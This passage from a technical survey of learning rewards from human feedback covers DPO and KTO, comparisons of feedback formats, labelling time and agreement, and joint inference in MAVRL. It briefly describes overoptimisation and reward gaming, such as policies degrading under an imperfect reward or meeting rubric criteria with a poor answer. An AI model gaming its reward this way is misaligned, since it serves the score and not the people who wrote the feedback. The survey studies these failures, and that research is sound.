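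Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that performance improved as the probability of preferred answers fell somewhat, and declined only when that probability fell too far. They trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged the summaries. All three methods overoptimised, even though they have no separate reward model. With weak penalties, most runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

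IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The smallest language model overoptimised almost immediately, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries, so developers can't rely on it to decide when to stop training.

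Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does for approval labels what DPO does for pairs. It compares an answer's implicit reward with a reference point z, an estimate of the policy's current KL penalty:

Approved answer: loss = 1 − σ(implicit reward − z)

Rejected answer: loss = 1 − σ(z − implicit reward)

In the example, z is 0.07. If a user approves of A, the loss is 1 − σ(0.58 − 0.07) = 0.37, and training makes A more likely. Nobody has to judge a second answer to the same prompt, so KTO can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from ordinary conversations. Developers can also give the rarer label more weight.

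KTO's loss also helps when labels are unreliable. If an approved answer's implicit reward is 5 below the reference point, the gradient with respect to that reward has a magnitude of only 0.007, compared with 0.99 for DPO at a reward gap of −5. A badly mislabelled example therefore has little effect on the policy, but so does a correct label on an answer the policy gets badly wrong. KTO also passes any bias in who clicks, and when, directly to the policy, whereas a developer with a separate reward model could check for this bias first.

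Training can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* does this for image generators. Its method scores several existing images for each prompt, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and subtracts the average share from each to get a weight. Scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.4 give weights of 0.26, −0.02, −0.10 and −0.15. Each image has a target for its implicit reward that is proportional to the image's weight, so training has a definite stopping point and the size of the gaps between scores still matters. But the policy learns only from existing images, so the reward model never scores the new kinds of images the policy begins to produce.

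## How the feedback types compare

Most experiments test only one or two feedback formats, and their results are hard to compare because they also use different tasks and algorithms. Metz and colleagues tested six formats under the same conditions: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences.

### Six formats in ten environments

The environments were six simulated robots that run, walk, hop or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. In each, the researchers trained expert agents on the true reward and saved copies of them at 20 stages of training. They then cut the behaviour of these copies into segments of up to 50 steps, which ranged from clumsy to expert. A program produced the feedback:

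| Format | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal bands and numbered them 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Chose the segment with the higher return and dropped pairs that were nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Let several experts act from the start of a segment and kept the best attempt |
| Correction | Paired that attempt with the original segment if it was better |
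| Description | Grouped similar states and actions and gave each group its average true reward |
| Descriptive preference | Chose the group with the higher average true reward |

The datasets contained 10,000 segments or groups. The researchers built five datasets per format, trained a reward model on each, and then trained a new agent on each reward model, keeping the reward model fixed. According to the main text, the agents trained with PPO. But according to the appendix, they used the same settings as the experts, and the settings listed for Hopper and Humanoid are for SAC.

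Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents. Other formats matched or beat comparisons in many environments, and in three environments some formats did as well as the true reward. The paper shows the agents' returns only as curves, but its appendix gives the returns of the five experts trained for each robot:

| Robot | Expert returns | Results with learned rewards |
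|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,908 to 5,550 | Averaging all six reward models matched the best single format |
| Walker2d | 3,098 to 5,860 | Averaging did no better than a typical single format |
| Swimmer | 295 to 359 | Demonstrations did best, but learned rewards fell well short of the true one |
| Ant | 3,602 to 4,306 | Learned rewards fell well short of the true one |
| Hopper | 3,192 to 3,557 | Fairly robust to errors in the feedback |
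| Humanoid | 5,404 to 6,255 | Nearly expert performance, especially with demonstrations |

The Walker2d experts all trained on the true reward, but the best received almost twice as much reward as the worst. So with five runs per feedback format, a moderate difference between two formats on Walker2d could easily be due to chance.

### Errors, correlation and smaller datasets

The researchers also added random errors to the rewards behind the labels. Descriptions were the most robust, and the errors hurt them badly only in Swimmer. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. The researchers did only three runs per error level, and they describe HalfCheetah as susceptible to errors in the main text but as robust in the appendix.

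These errors were also milder than many human ones, because they mostly reversed comparisons between segments of similar quality. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate human error. The errors were independent, so a model fitted to thousands of descriptions can average them out, which it can't do with a mistake that all raters share.

A high correlation between the learned and true rewards did not reliably lead to a good agent. In Ant the correlation was high and the agents did poorly, while in Humanoid it was lower and they did nearly as well as the experts. One possible reason is that a learned reward can differ from the true one and still favour the same actions, as the optimal advantage does in the grid example. The correlation can also be high on recorded behaviour, where the researchers measured it, while the reward model is wrong in states that a new agent reaches.

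With fewer labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The smaller datasets were samples from the full ones, so they kept rating bands and groups that the program had computed from all the data. Even so, descriptions' lead with 10,000 labels may not hold with the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot.

### Averaging the reward models

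Metz and colleagues also combined the six formats by averaging the predictions of their separately trained reward models. The predictions have different scales, so the researchers normalised them first. A second version gave more weight to confident models. Each reward model contained four overlapping sub-networks, and the spread of their predictions, σ, served as a measure of uncertainty:

combined reward = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σᵢ) / Σᵢ (1 / σᵢ)

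For example, suppose one model predicts 1.0 with a spread of 0.2 and another predicts −0.5 with a spread of 0.8. The weights are 5 and 1.25, so the combined reward is 0.70, compared with 0.25 for a plain average.

In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single format and clearly beat the average format. In Walker2d, it performed at or below the average. The researchers suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. The sub-networks also learn from the same labels, so their predictions can match closely even where those labels are wrong.

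Choosing which formats to include may work better than averaging all of them. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah with feedback on single steps, every pair of formats that left out corrections did better than either format alone. Corrections were the weakest format, and combinations that included them did worse. But a developer without access to the true reward would find it harder to tell which format to leave out.

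### What the simulated labels leave out

The program computed most of the labels from the true reward, and some formats revealed more of it than others. A comparison shows only which of two segments has the higher return. A rating places one segment's return in one of ten bands. A description gives the average true reward for a small region of states and actions, which is almost exactly what the reward model has to learn. With 10,000 descriptions, the reward model is close to learning from a table of correct answers, so their strong results are unsurprising. People could hardly supply such values, since they would have to score thousands of groups of joint angles and motor commands.

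Descriptions also indicate how much reward a typical step deserves, which comparisons of equally long segments don't. This information could help in Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. It can't explain the whole advantage of descriptions, because descriptive preferences also did well, and they only indicate which group is better.

Discounting may have put ratings and comparisons at a further disadvantage. The program based these labels on discounted returns, but the printed loss functions add up the predicted rewards without discounting. In the driving tasks the discount factor was 0.8, so the first 10 steps of a 50-step segment carried 89% of the label's weight, yet the reward model had to fit the label with a sum that weights every step equally. Descriptions avoid this mismatch because they apply to single steps.

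Researchers who simulate labels also assume that people judge by the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour, with each segment's total reward shown on screen to help with close cases. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A simulated label would have favoured the segment with the higher total.

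In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, people often gave different ratings to segments with similar returns, but agents trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. Simulation may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well ratings work on simple robot tasks. The result doesn't show that simulation ranks the feedback formats correctly, because switching to human feedback could reduce performance by a different amount for each format.

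The experiment also doesn't show which format makes the best use of a person's time, because each format had the same number of labels rather than the same amount of human effort. At 19 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 53 hours, and the same number of demonstrations would probably take far longer.

### Time per judgement

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed when to ask for scores and when to ask for comparisons. They proved that, with suitably chosen pairs, the squared error in the estimated quality of a fixed set of items shrinks in proportion to 1/n in both cases, where n is the number of judgements. The formats differ only by a constant factor. If k is that factor, t the time per judgement and T the total time available, then n = T/t and:

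error ≈ k × t / T

The better format is therefore the one with the smaller product of k and t. For example, a score that takes twice as long as a comparison is worthwhile only if its k is less than half as large. The error also depends on which pairs people compare. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error can grow at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, compared with the square when the pairs are well spread. This theory is only a rough guide for reward models, because they use one network for all items instead of estimating a separate quality for each.

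Studies disagree about which format is faster:

- White and colleagues' rater, who judged robot clips, was faster with ratings.
- In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged paintings. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds per rating and from 21 to 28 seconds per comparison.
- *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found average times of 25 to 29 seconds per rating and 8 to 14 seconds per comparison, but its timing table covers only five people.
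- In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds per rating, and comparisons had no clear advantage. The paper still calls comparisons time-efficient, on the argument that reading two captions takes up much of the time.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the content being judged. A comparison requires looking at two items instead of one but avoids placing an item on a scale, so comparisons should be fastest when the items are quick to take in but hard to score. Reading time matters to a developer as much as decision time, so comparing two long answers can be slow even if the choice is easy.

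The total time also depends on how many judgements a project collects. The 15 art experts spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons, although the time per judgement was similar. Rating a hundred paintings takes each person 100 judgements, while comparing every pair would take 4,950. A reward model can generalise from some of the pairs, so it doesn't need them all.

Written or spoken reasons take much longer to give than a judgement alone. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged the harmlessness and helpfulness of chatbot answers. A judgement took just under a minute on average, and explaining it aloud took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. A critique collected this way would have to be as useful as about six plain judgements to justify the time.

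Simple feedback formats can also be too coarse. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that yes-or-no ratings are quick and easy to give, but that a robot needs more of them. In a remote user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one of two options. When the questions were chosen by the same method, slider answers led to better predictions of people's later judgements than plain choices did.

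A fairer experiment would give each format the same amount of time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this for two interfaces, giving ten experts 21 minutes with each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Types of Human Feedback*, an undated poster by Brown, Ek and Mullins, reports preliminary results in which mixing comparisons and demonstrations often beat using either alone, even with total human time held constant.

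### The effort of demonstrating

Demonstrations take physical effort as well as time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people compare simulated paths of a robot arm carrying a mug. They then compared these people's answers to a standard workload questionnaire with those of 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not statistically significant. With physical demand excluded, the workload averages were 20.1 and 22.7, so the study gives little evidence that comparing is mentally easier than demonstrating. With two separate groups of 12, it could have missed a moderate difference.

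People also struggle to attend to everything at once while demonstrating. Someone keeping a mug upright may pay less attention to its distance from a laptop, and the robot may learn a reward that ignores distance. In the same study, telling participants which feature the robot was uncertain about made comparisons easier and improved the learned reward. However, the experimenters knew which feature the robot had failed to learn. A real robot would have to identify that feature itself and could direct people's attention to the wrong one. Some participants also disliked focusing on one feature because they wanted to balance several.

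A correction can save effort when the robot is already close to the right behaviour. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), people chose to keep demonstrating the whole task when the robot was still far from the right behaviour after two demonstrations. Demonstrations also need an interface built for each environment, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) points out, while one comparison screen can serve many tasks.

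### Agreement and errors

Ratings from different people often differ slightly. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, pairs of human raters gave exactly the same score 46% to 53% of the time and came within one point 78% to 82% of the time. Pairs of language-model judges matched exactly more often, 57% to 61% of the time. But in the reported comparisons between a model and a person, only 37% to 44% of scores matched exactly, so the models may have agreed with one another partly because they shared biases.

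Annotators sometimes agree more when they compare items than when they rate them individually. This was true in the image-caption study, while results in the five-person art study varied by rater. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators agreed more about the two best translation systems when they saw the translations side by side. For other pairs of systems, how the methods ranked on agreement depended on the language. Comparing agreement rates across formats requires care, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time when choosing between two options, but a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

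Researchers can measure accuracy, unlike agreement, only when they know the right answer. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), an earlier version of the work by Shah and colleagues, reports seven experiments with online workers. Workers took longer to score items than to compare them in all seven, and turning the scores into comparisons usually produced more errors than asking for comparisons directly. The paper concludes that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one.

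A later analysis of the same data, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), concludes that direct and converted comparisons differ most on subjective questions because those questions had lower p-values. This is weak evidence, since p-values also depend on the number of responses, which ranged from 388 to 1,000.

The format can also change what people pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes pairs of chatbot answers for which ratings and rankings disagreed. For one pair, the annotators who ranked the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who ranked answers tended to write about the differences between them and often gave longer explanations. Some disagreements between formats may therefore come from people applying different standards, and more labels of the same kind would not fix those.

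None of these studies gives an error rate for demonstrations that can be compared with those for ratings and comparisons. Unlike a comparison, which is wrong if the person picks the worse option, a demonstration can be good in some respects and poor in others. Measuring its errors requires knowing both the true reward and the best behaviour the person could have shown.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each format

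| Format | Information it carries | Cost to the person | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two items is better | Low, but two items to view | The choice depends on the gap between two scores | Shows no absolute quality |
| Graded preference | Which is better and roughly by how much | Slightly more than a comparison | Raters use the grades consistently | Hand-set margins or weights distort the gaps |
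| Ranking | The order of several items | Grows with the number of items | Other options don't affect the odds between two items | One misplaced item affects many pairs |
| Rating | A position on a fixed scale | One item to view, plus learning the scale | Raters use the scale in the same way | Strict and generous raters reverse the order |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one item is acceptable | Very low | Clicks reflect quality | The model learns who clicks and when |
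| Demonstration | A full example of good behaviour | High effort and skill | The person chose well among known options | Copies mistakes and says little about unvisited states |
| Correction | One fault and a better version | Moderate | The change is an improvement | Teaches harmful or needlessly long edits |
| Stop signal | When behaviour became unacceptable | Low effort, but constant attention | The developer knows what the person expected next | The agent learns to do nothing |
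| Step label | Which step is wrong | Careful, often expert, reading | People can judge steps separately | The policy splits, merges or omits steps |
| Marked passage | The place and type of a fault | Careful reading | Unmarked text has no faults | Overlooks missing content |
| Attribute | How much of each quality is present | One judgement per quality | The list covers every quality that matters | Leaves out a quality or counts it twice |
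| Highlight or keypoint | Which objects or moments matter | Moderate | The person marks everything relevant | Hides a missed object or points to a past goal |
| Description | One value for many similar situations | Few judgements, but hard ones | Similar situations deserve similar rewards | An average hides a rare disaster |
| Critique | Reasons for a judgement | Several times that of a plain judgement | A language model interprets the comment correctly | The revision ignores the comment or adds errors |
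| Rubric | Separate criteria and their weights | High at first, then low | The criteria cover what matters | The policy meets the criteria with a poor answer |

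## Learning one reward from several feedback types

A developer often has several kinds of feedback on one task, such as a few demonstrations, a few hundred comparisons and a record of every time a supervisor pressed stop. Each kind leaves gaps that another can fill. For example, comparisons don't determine the reward's absolute level, and demonstrations provide little information about states the expert never visited. To get one reward from all of it, developers can use each kind in a separate stage, combine their losses in a weighted sum, average separately trained reward models, or multiply the likelihoods of all the feedback.

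### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Baur and colleagues report that most earlier work combines only demonstrations and comparisons, and uses the demonstrations mainly as a starting point. Their examples include the robotics paper *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2022), in which people first give demonstrations and the robot then asks them to compare trajectories.

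It makes sense to start with demonstrations because an untrained policy behaves almost at random, and comparing two clips of a robot falling over teaches the reward model little about good behaviour. Demonstrations get the policy past that phase, and comparisons can then correct habits it copied from the demonstrator. The HelpSteer2 reward model that learned from ratings before comparisons followed a similar pattern.

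If a reward network is trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second, and only its weights carry over, the second stage can overwrite what the network learned in the first. Suppose the network learned from demonstrations to give spilling water a reward of −5. If no comparison includes a spill, training on comparisons can move that reward to −1 without raising the loss on the comparisons. Mixing some demonstrations into the second stage prevents this, but the developer has to decide how much they should count.

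### A weighted sum of losses

That decision also arises when one network trains on all formats at once and minimises a weighted sum:

loss = w₁ × comparison loss + w₂ × rating loss + w₃ × demonstration loss

The losses have different units, so equal weights don't give the formats equal influence. In the running example, a rating of 8 for answer A gave a squared-error gradient of −13.6 on A's score, 44 times as large as the −0.310 from the choice of A over B. A weight of 0.023 on the rating loss would balance the two, but only at the current score. Once A's score reaches 7.9, the rating's gradient shrinks to −0.2, and the weight reduces it further to about −0.005.

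The number of labels complicates the choice further. Suppose a developer has one demonstration and 25 comparisons. Adding up the losses gives the larger dataset more weight, while averaging them within each format gives the one demonstration as much weight as all 25 comparisons. Baur and colleagues call such weights arbitrary. They point out that *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* relies on them, and that they depend on design choices such as how often each format is sampled during training.

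A weight can have a definite meaning, however. If ratings equal the true score plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, maximum likelihood gives the squared error a weight of 1/(2s²). The weight is 0.5 for raters who are typically off by one point and 0.056 for raters typically off by three. Choosing every weight this way turns the weighted sum into joint inference.

### Averaging separate reward models

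A developer can also train one reward model per format and average their outputs, as Metz and colleagues did with six. This avoids balancing losses, but the scale of the outputs becomes a problem instead. Suppose two models disagree about options X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ratings | 10 | 0 |
| Model trained on comparisons | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | 5 | 0.5 |
| Average after rescaling each model to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

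X has the higher plain average, as it does in the ratings model. The comparisons model would need a gap of more than 10 to reverse that result. But the size of its gap depends partly on regularisation and on the assumed β, so a gap of 1 may reflect just as firm a preference as the ratings model's gap of 10.

Rescaling removes this accident and produces a tie, but it would do so even if the ratings model had learned from five labels and the comparisons model from a thousand. Weighting by uncertainty, as in one version of Metz and colleagues' ensemble, can break the tie in favour of the model trained on more labels if the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

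When each feedback type trains a separate reward model, data from one type also can't make up for missing data in another during training. A model trained only on demonstrations still outputs a reward for states far from the expert's path, even though that reward reflects little more than the network's starting weights. It is then averaged with estimates from other models that may have much better data for those states.

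### Multiplying the likelihoods

Joint inference looks for a single reward that explains all the feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known, their probabilities multiply:

P(all feedback | r) = P(comparisons | r) × P(demonstrations | r) × P(stops | r) × …

Take the three routes with steps and mud again. Each step costs 1, and the cost of a patch of mud, m, is 0, 1 or 3, with equal probability. A person demonstrates route 1, prefers route 2 to route 3, and leaves the off switch alone when a robot is about to cross one patch of mud to collect something worth 2. Carrying on is then worth 2 − m, and staying put is worth 0. With β = 1 for every format:

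| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of route 1 | 0.665 | 0.936 | 0.993 |
| Route 2 preferred to route 3 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| Switch left alone | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Product | 0.158 | 0.500 | 0.265 |
| Probability after all three | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The demonstration and the comparison each fit the highest cost best, while the unpressed switch best fits the lowest. The middle value fits best only when the three probabilities are multiplied together. The scores don't need rescaling because each row is a probability computed from the same candidate reward. The order of the rows doesn't matter either, so a method that handles the feedback in stages reaches the same answer if it passes on the full set of probabilities rather than its best guess.

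The independence assumption can fail. Someone who has misunderstood the task will give misleading demonstrations and comparisons, and multiplying the two likelihoods counts the comparisons as independent evidence for what the demonstrations suggest.

### A rationality coefficient for each format

In joint inference, β does much of the work that weights do in a weighted sum. Suppose a comparison and a demonstration disagree about two routes. Under one candidate reward the first route is better by 1, and under the other the second route is better by 1. A choice between the two routes multiplies the odds of the reward that agrees with it by exp(β), so the assumed coefficients settle the dispute:

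| β for the comparison | β for the demonstration | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 for the comparison |
| 1 | 1 | Even |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 to 1 for the demonstration |

If the person finds comparing easy and demonstrating hard, the first row is correct. Setting β to 1 for both ignores the comparison's greater reliability, and setting β too high for the demonstration reverses the conclusion.

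Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in simulated grids, using demonstrations, comparisons and stops as feedback. The robot received five pieces of feedback and updated its belief over 1,000 candidate rewards. When the simulated person was very unreliable, the robot learned much better rewards with a β fitted to calibration data than with a default of 1, and did about as well as with the true β.

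They also proved why guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is still a best fit at any β, and a low β only leaves the robot less certain.

Real errors aren't purely random, so the researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. For demonstrations, fitting β helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment. It didn't help when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because no single level of noise described their behaviour well across different rewards. Even where fitting β helped, the robot often did much worse than one given the exact bias.

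In a study with seven people, fitted β coefficients improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by making the controls slip, so the study shows that β can matter for real people but not how often it does.

### How MAVRL learns from four formats

The mud example has three candidate rewards, whereas a neural network can represent far too many to check one by one. MAVRL, which Baur and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of probability distributions for one close to the exact answer. In this family, the reward for each state and action follows a normal distribution. One training step goes as follows:

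1. The program draws a batch of labels from each format.
2. For every state and action in the batch, the reward network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ².
3. The program samples a reward, r = μ + σε, where ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, draws of −1 and 1 give rewards of 0.3 and 0.7. Gradient descent can adjust both μ and σ through this formula.
4. The action-value network estimates Q for the same states and actions.
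5. Each format's feedback model computes the probability of its labels.
6. The program combines the results into one loss and updates the networks.

The feedback models draw on different quantities:

| Format | Depends on | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Sampled rewards | Bradley-Terry |
| Ratings | Sampled rewards | Ordinal regression with learned thresholds |
| Demonstrations | Action values | Demonstrated action against the alternatives |
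| Stops | Action values | Hazard that grows as mistakes accumulate |

The loss contains one term per format and two penalties:

loss = − Σₘ log P(feedback of type m) + λ_KL × KL(learned rewards ‖ prior) + λ_TD × mismatch

The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 has a KL divergence of 1.25 from the prior, so a confident estimate has to fit the feedback better to offset this penalty. Where there is no feedback, σ can stay large.

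The mismatch term is a penalty that keeps the reward network consistent with the action values. Demonstrations and stops affect the reward network only through this penalty, so λ_TD can't be zero when they are used. The same squared error adds more to the penalty when σ is smaller. For example, if the action values imply a reward of −1 and the mean is −0.8, the squared error adds 2.0 at σ = 0.1 and 0.08 at σ = 0.5.

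Baur and colleagues emphasise that MAVRL needs no hand-set weights between formats and that adding a format requires only a new likelihood. However, the objective as printed averages the log-likelihoods within each format, whereas multiplying the likelihoods would sum them. With averaging, a single demonstration gets the same weight as 256 stops combined. The appendix mentions optional importance weighting, which may correct this.

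The developer still has to set λ_KL and λ_TD. The researchers say that results were stable over a broad range of values, but they tuned both separately for every environment and combination of formats, along with the learning rate, batch size and network width.

### Results with four formats

The tests covered three grids and three control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A score of 0 stands for random behaviour and 100 for a policy trained on the true reward:

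| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

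Combining all four formats gave the best or tied-best result in four of the six environments. On the cliff and trap grids, the combination beat the best single format by about 16 or 17 points. On CartPole, ratings alone also reached 100, and on Acrobot and LunarLander, demonstrations alone did better than the full combination. The table therefore doesn't support, for these three environments, the claim in the conference site's plain-language summary that combining formats "reliably beat using any single type alone".

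The combination scored far higher than averaging separately trained reward models, which got 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. Baur and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' different scales. On the sparse grid, averaging came close, at 94.1. They also tested a Bayesian method that solves the task again for each reward it considers. It took about 155 seconds per run on the grids, while MAVRL took under five and did about as well or better.

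Combining feedback formats also brought the learned rewards closer to the true ones. On the grids, the researchers measured this with the EPIC distance, which ignores differences that can't change the best policy. Combining all four formats gave the smallest distance on two grids and the second smallest on the third. When the researchers changed the environment after training the reward, for example by making actions less predictable, policies retrained on the combined reward usually lost less performance than those retrained on single-format rewards. On LunarLander, demonstrations alone also held up well.

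### The same number of labels

These comparisons favour the combination in one respect, because it received every label that the single formats received separately. On the grids that meant 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops, or 385 labels in all. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a fixed total, which was 64 labels on the grids. A search program decided how to divide them among the formats:

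| Grid | Best single format | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |

With so few labels, splitting them among all four feedback types no longer helped. Comparisons alone clearly beat the full mixture on the trap grid, but their lead on the sparse grid could be due to chance. A well-chosen pair of feedback types did best on every grid, although its lead over comparisons on the trap grid was negligible. Performance with stops fell most, dropping from 84.1 to 16.9 on the cliff grid when the number of stops was cut from 256 to 64.

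The result went the other way on LunarLander, where all four formats scored 112.4 with at most 256 labels, compared with 93.5 with 800 labels in the main test. Extra labels alone are unlikely to have lowered the score, so the division of labels and the training settings probably matter a great deal. The cliff grid results also suggest this, since 64 ratings scored 41.1 in the main test and 61.6 in the second. Baur and colleagues warn in their code notes that retraining with identical settings can give quite different results for a single run, though the published averages reduce this variation.

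The search also selected settings by true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. In the equal-budget test, it tried 125 to 200 settings per combination and kept the one whose policies earned the most. The results therefore show what each mixture can achieve with good settings, but someone who has only the feedback might not find those settings.

### When one format is wrong

A program generated all the feedback, using the same kinds of formula that MAVRL uses to interpret it. To see what happens when a feedback model is wrong, Baur and colleagues made one format at a time much noisier than the model assumed, or, for stops, changed how readily the supervisor intervened. Demonstrations came from a nearly random policy with β = 0.1, for example, while the model assumed β = 10. The table gives performance as a share of the normal score, with all four formats in use:

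| Corrupted format | Cliff | Sparse rewards | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Demonstrations | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| All of them | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The other formats could compensate for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. On the cliff and sparse grids, corrupting only the demonstrations did about as much damage as corrupting everything. The normal scores in these runs suggest that they used the main test's allocation. If so, one bad demonstration outweighed 384 good labels.

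This is the error that Ghosal and colleagues warn about most. A demonstration also contributes a choice at every step, so one careless demonstration supplies many pieces of false evidence. The other formats still gave some protection, since with demonstrations alone the same corruption cut performance to 19% of normal on the cliff grid and 10% on the sparse grid.

### Choosing which format to request

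A robot that can combine feedback types can also choose which type to ask for next. In Ghosal and colleagues' method, the robot chooses the request with the highest expected information gain. For each possible request, it predicts the answers the person might give, calculates how much each would change its current belief about the reward, and averages these changes, weighted by the probability of each answer.

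The best format depends on β even when β is the same for every format. Suppose a reward has two features, and the robot doesn't know whether the person likes or dislikes each one, so there are four equally likely rewards. The person can demonstrate any of 16 routes. Four of them combine the features in every possible way and are worth between −2 and 2, while the other 12 have neither feature and are worth 0. In a comparison, the robot shows two routes that differ only in one feature, which makes one route better by 2:

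| β | Information from a demonstration | Information from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.89 bits | 0.98 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.10 bits | 0.16 bits |

A careful demonstrator picks the best of 16 routes and reveals nearly everything at once. A careless one usually picks one of the 12 routes that reveal nothing, which the comparison leaves out. Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their grids and concluded that the usual practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons isn't always right.

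A wrong β can therefore make the robot request the wrong feedback format and misinterpret the answer. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations were almost random (β = 0.1), but the robot assumed β = 1 for both. Using the correct β to choose requests was especially valuable here, because once the robot asked for comparisons, underestimating their reliability did little harm. In another simulation, where the default β overestimated the reliability of every format, using the correct β to interpret answers had a significant effect. In the seven-person study, fitted β values were also particularly helpful when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons.

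HSCOT, a teaching algorithm by Larian and colleagues, chooses feedback from the teacher's side. It lists every constraint on the reward that any available feedback could supply. It then picks environments and pieces of feedback within them, each time taking whichever adds the most constraints not yet covered. If a demonstration covers constraints 1, 2 and 3, a comparison covers 3 and 4, and a stop covers only 4, the algorithm takes the demonstration and then either of the others.

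HSCOT covered every constraint in the two sets of simulated grids, while the same number of requests for randomly drawn feedback covered only a small fraction. It also needed fewer environments, averaging 12 for stops in grids with lava, compared with 15 for random selection. But the teacher has to know the true reward, so a robot that is still learning that reward can't run the algorithm.

Both methods count how many requests a person answers, not how long the answers take. In the two-feature example at β = 3, a demonstration carries about 1.9 times as much information as a comparison, so it gives more information per minute only if it takes less than about 1.9 times as long. Ghosal and colleagues leave the time and mental effort of giving feedback to future work.
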